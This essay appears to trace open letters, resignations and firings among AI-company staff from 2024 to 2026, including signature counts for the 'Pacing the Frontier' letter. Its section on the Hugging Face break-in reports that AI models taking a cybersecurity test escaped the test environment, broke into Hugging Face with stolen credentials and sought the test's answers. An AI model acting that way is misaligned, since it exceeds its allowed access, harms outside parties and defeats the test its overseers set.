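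Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle general AI responsibly. The company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. His resignation helped to change this policy. After journalists revealed the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

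In June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. According to The Hill, they wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

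Someone who feared extinction and someone who feared biased software could both have signed the letter, so it is weak evidence of which dangers worried the signatories. It is better evidence of how strongly they felt. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on safety policies, later met part of the signatories' demand by protecting some employees who report catastrophic risks.

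People often have several reasons for leaving. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015, left OpenAI in October 2024 and wrote that neither the leading companies nor the world was ready for general AI. He also wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and might have left for those reasons alone.

### Surveillance and weapons

*We Will Not Be Divided* responded to a dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The signers said the department was threatening to force Anthropic to comply by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production (Lee 2026). They worked for Anthropic's competitors, but they urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands, according to Engadget's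 *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* mentions reports that Google and OpenAI were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signers thought the department was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in, which works only if "none of us know where the others stand". Someone at Google might be willing to refuse if people at OpenAI would too, and a public list of names shows each group that the other exists. The organisers verified that signers were current or former employees, but let them stay anonymous.

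The concern in these letters differs from Bostrom's, which is that people could lose control of a superintelligent AI. A surveillance system, or a weapon that reliably kills the people its owner chooses, is dangerous because it does what its owner wants. An engineer could therefore sign a letter without believing that superintelligence is possible.

An early count of signatures on the letter about military use included 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI. Five months later, in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, which was about the danger of AI outrunning human control, had 191 from Google and 330 from OpenAI on its first day. The two letters therefore drew similar numbers at Google, while the July letter drew about seven times as many at OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the counts come from different stages of the two campaigns and OpenAI's management supported only the July letter. Even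 so, much of the staff activism at Google was about military use rather than fear of superintelligence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models found an unknown flaw in a server inside the test environment and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then entered its systems with stolen credentials and further exploits.

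Hugging Face detected the break-in, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it had deactivated the more capable of the two models and restricted access to it. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

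*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after the disclosure. The hack affected at least some of the signers. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people there had thought. But the hack probably didn't inspire the letter. Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a pause, and if the idea had come from the hack, the organisers would have had only seven days to write the statement, agree it with rival companies and collect more than a thousand signatures. The letter also doesn't mention Hugging Face. It seems more likely that the hack made people readier to sign a letter already in preparation.

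The signers' published comments support this. Hardly any mention the hack or books. Many describe the speed of progress, often from the writer's own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic recalled that a year earlier he wrote code himself, with some help from Claude, but now he gave it general instructions and it ran the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training there, wrote that the models did more of the work every month. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but told his followers that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

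### What the July letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society may then need time to deal with the risks, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

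This describes Good's intelligence explosion in the language of a policy document, without using the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The 2026 signers proposed the beginnings of a remedy, whereas the executives who signed the 2023 statement had named extinction but proposed no remedy.

The signers also did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. Those who did want a pause could still accept the text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google feared slowing AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.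 Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a start-up, worried that a badly designed slowdown would put AI under the control of a few people.

Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. The list gives an employer for every signer, but readers have to rely on the organisers for the employers of anonymous signers. The organisers evidently knew who some signers were. An OpenAI employee who writes online as "roon" signed with a real name, and says the organisers chose to print the pseudonym because it was "cooler".

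### How many people signed

akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list has 1,134 signatures, 867 of them with names. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 mostly worked for smaller companies, though one came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and Sutskever was among the new names. The highest published figure is "nearly 1,400", which CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) gave in September.

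On the evening of 28 July, the commentator Andrew Trask calculated the share of each company's staff who had signed the open letter. thezvi reproduces the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*: 546 of 5,567 people at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). Across the three companies, about 4% had signed.

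Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs, so the errors could be large. Some people listed as employees have left or are contractors, and some employees have no profile. By one published figure, OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in 2026, which would mean 7.8% had signed.

Trask calculated the Google percentage by dividing the number of signers by the staff of DeepMind, but most of these signers gave their employer simply as Google, and at least one worked in its cloud business. As a share of Google's total staff of roughly 187,000, the signers make up about 0.1%. Trask also counted signers by searching the website for each company's name, so the counts may include a few mentions in people's comments.

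Even exact percentages would not measure how many employees disagreed with the letter. More than 200 people signed after the first day, so anyone who treated non-signers as dissenters on 28 July would have counted them. Others may not have seen the letter, may avoid all petitions, or may not want their names on a list that journalists search. Some probably shared the fear but disliked the proposal, because they distrusted the American government or thought the text too weak. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would leave out many junior staff and mean that much more than 4% of well-known researchers signed.

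### Whether the letter came from below

Many company leaders signed this letter, though staff usually write open letters to put pressure on them. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic said it supported the letter. OpenAI said the world might one day need to "pace the rate of AI advancement" and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do that. The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

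Lower-ranking employees also contributed. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing", according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Two non-profit groups were also involved, so the letter appears to be the joint work of staff, campaigners and management.

Because management at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the request, employees there could sign it without annoying their bosses, giving up pay or changing their work. The signers asked the government only to prepare for a decision that somebody else might make later. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop."

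The signers reply to Sinofsky that a company stopping alone might achieve little. Two companies are both safer if they both slow down, but if only one does, it loses customers and researchers while the other builds the same dangerous system with little or no delay. Each therefore keeps going, even if both would prefer to slow down together. This argument is sound up to a point, and it explains why staff would turn to a government, but it also gives every executive a permanent excuse for not slowing down. OpenAI did pause some of its work after the hack, so a company can evidently do something on its own.

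OpenAI gave up little by supporting the letter. It also signed a letter that Microsoft had led a few days earlier in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, so AI development would be harder to slow down if many powerful models were open-weight.

Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of models hacking companies while the signers think of machines replacing humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. If they are right, the number of signatures does not show how many signers fear extinction.

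There is still good evidence that many signatories meant what they signed. Comments were optional, and those who wrote them often went further than the text. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the attempt to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was making catastrophe more likely by racing. At least three signatories had already signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024, when doing so was riskier.

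Pressure from management also explains less than it might seem to. Amodei signed the letter and his company endorsed it, but about nine in ten of its employees had not signed by that evening. If staff had felt obliged to follow him, far more would have signed. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers stayed anonymous, which suggests that some of them thought signing was risky.

*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google didn't immediately reply. Signatures from those companies are therefore better evidence of independent concern, especially at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg was publicly arguing the opposite, but there were far fewer of them than from Anthropic. The gap could mean that an employer's approval encourages people to sign, or that worried people choose to work at Anthropic. The signatures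 alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first stage of training. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Huamani (2026), of the Associated Press, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

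He said that OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but believed that less careful competitors would win if Anthropic stopped. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take on everyone's behalf. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race but did not call it fake.

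Coxon also responded to the claim that talk of extinction is marketing. Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. He gave up his job and had no AI company to promote, so he is more credible on this than a chief executive. But he was describing other people's private remarks, and he was trying to persuade his former colleagues to demand change.

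He did not think disaster was inevitable. He believed the Hugging Face attack had made American companies more likely to agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. That position went well beyond the letter he had signed six weeks earlier.

Anthropic did not dispute Coxon's account of what its staff believe. After publicly agreeing with him, Evan Hubinger wrote in a later post that Anthropic's risk report acknowledges the concern but rates the chance of present systems gaining that kind of power as low. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to that post. The post is consistent with Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, which covered the coming decade rather than present models.

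### What changed afterwards

Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's posts the next day, saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already been calling for limits on AI before Coxon resigned. The White House was also working on a voluntary system for reviewing some models before release, but that work followed a June executive order that came before both the letter and the resignation.

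The companies' behaviour changed less than their language. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Nine days later, its chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay doubting that any laboratory could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for everyone. Pachocki sincerely holds this view, but he is still in charge of research at a company that is speeding up.

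By early December the idea of pacing had led to some specific proposals. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing, with a plan for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken on its own. OpenAI had published figures on how well its successive models predict text, and suggested that other companies do the same so that outsiders could track the speed of progress. Enforcing a slowdown would require a measure of this kind, though publishing one doesn't itself slow progress.

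In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff objections and resignations have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He thinks many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear losing scarce researchers who decide they are working for the "bad guys". This gives staff power that outside critics lack, at least while their skills are hard to replace. If AI takes over more of the research, as the signers of the July letter expect, employees may lose some of that power when they most want to use it.

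Wiblin, who campaigns for stricter oversight, also describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic was quietly promoting. Under it, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a court in Washington accepted it, and each order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company may have good reasons to want protection from arbitrary orders, but Anthropic had endorsed tools for slowing AI down, and the bill would make one of them very hard to use.

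By then, the freedom to criticise an employer, which the signers of *A Right to Warn* had demanded in 2024, was again in dispute at OpenAI. The company had fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had signed the July letter, and Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information to the press and said the company had dismissed them over conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. They don't claim that OpenAI fired them for signing, and the letter gives only their side. But they wrote that former colleagues, 394 of whom they say had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, were now afraid to speak.
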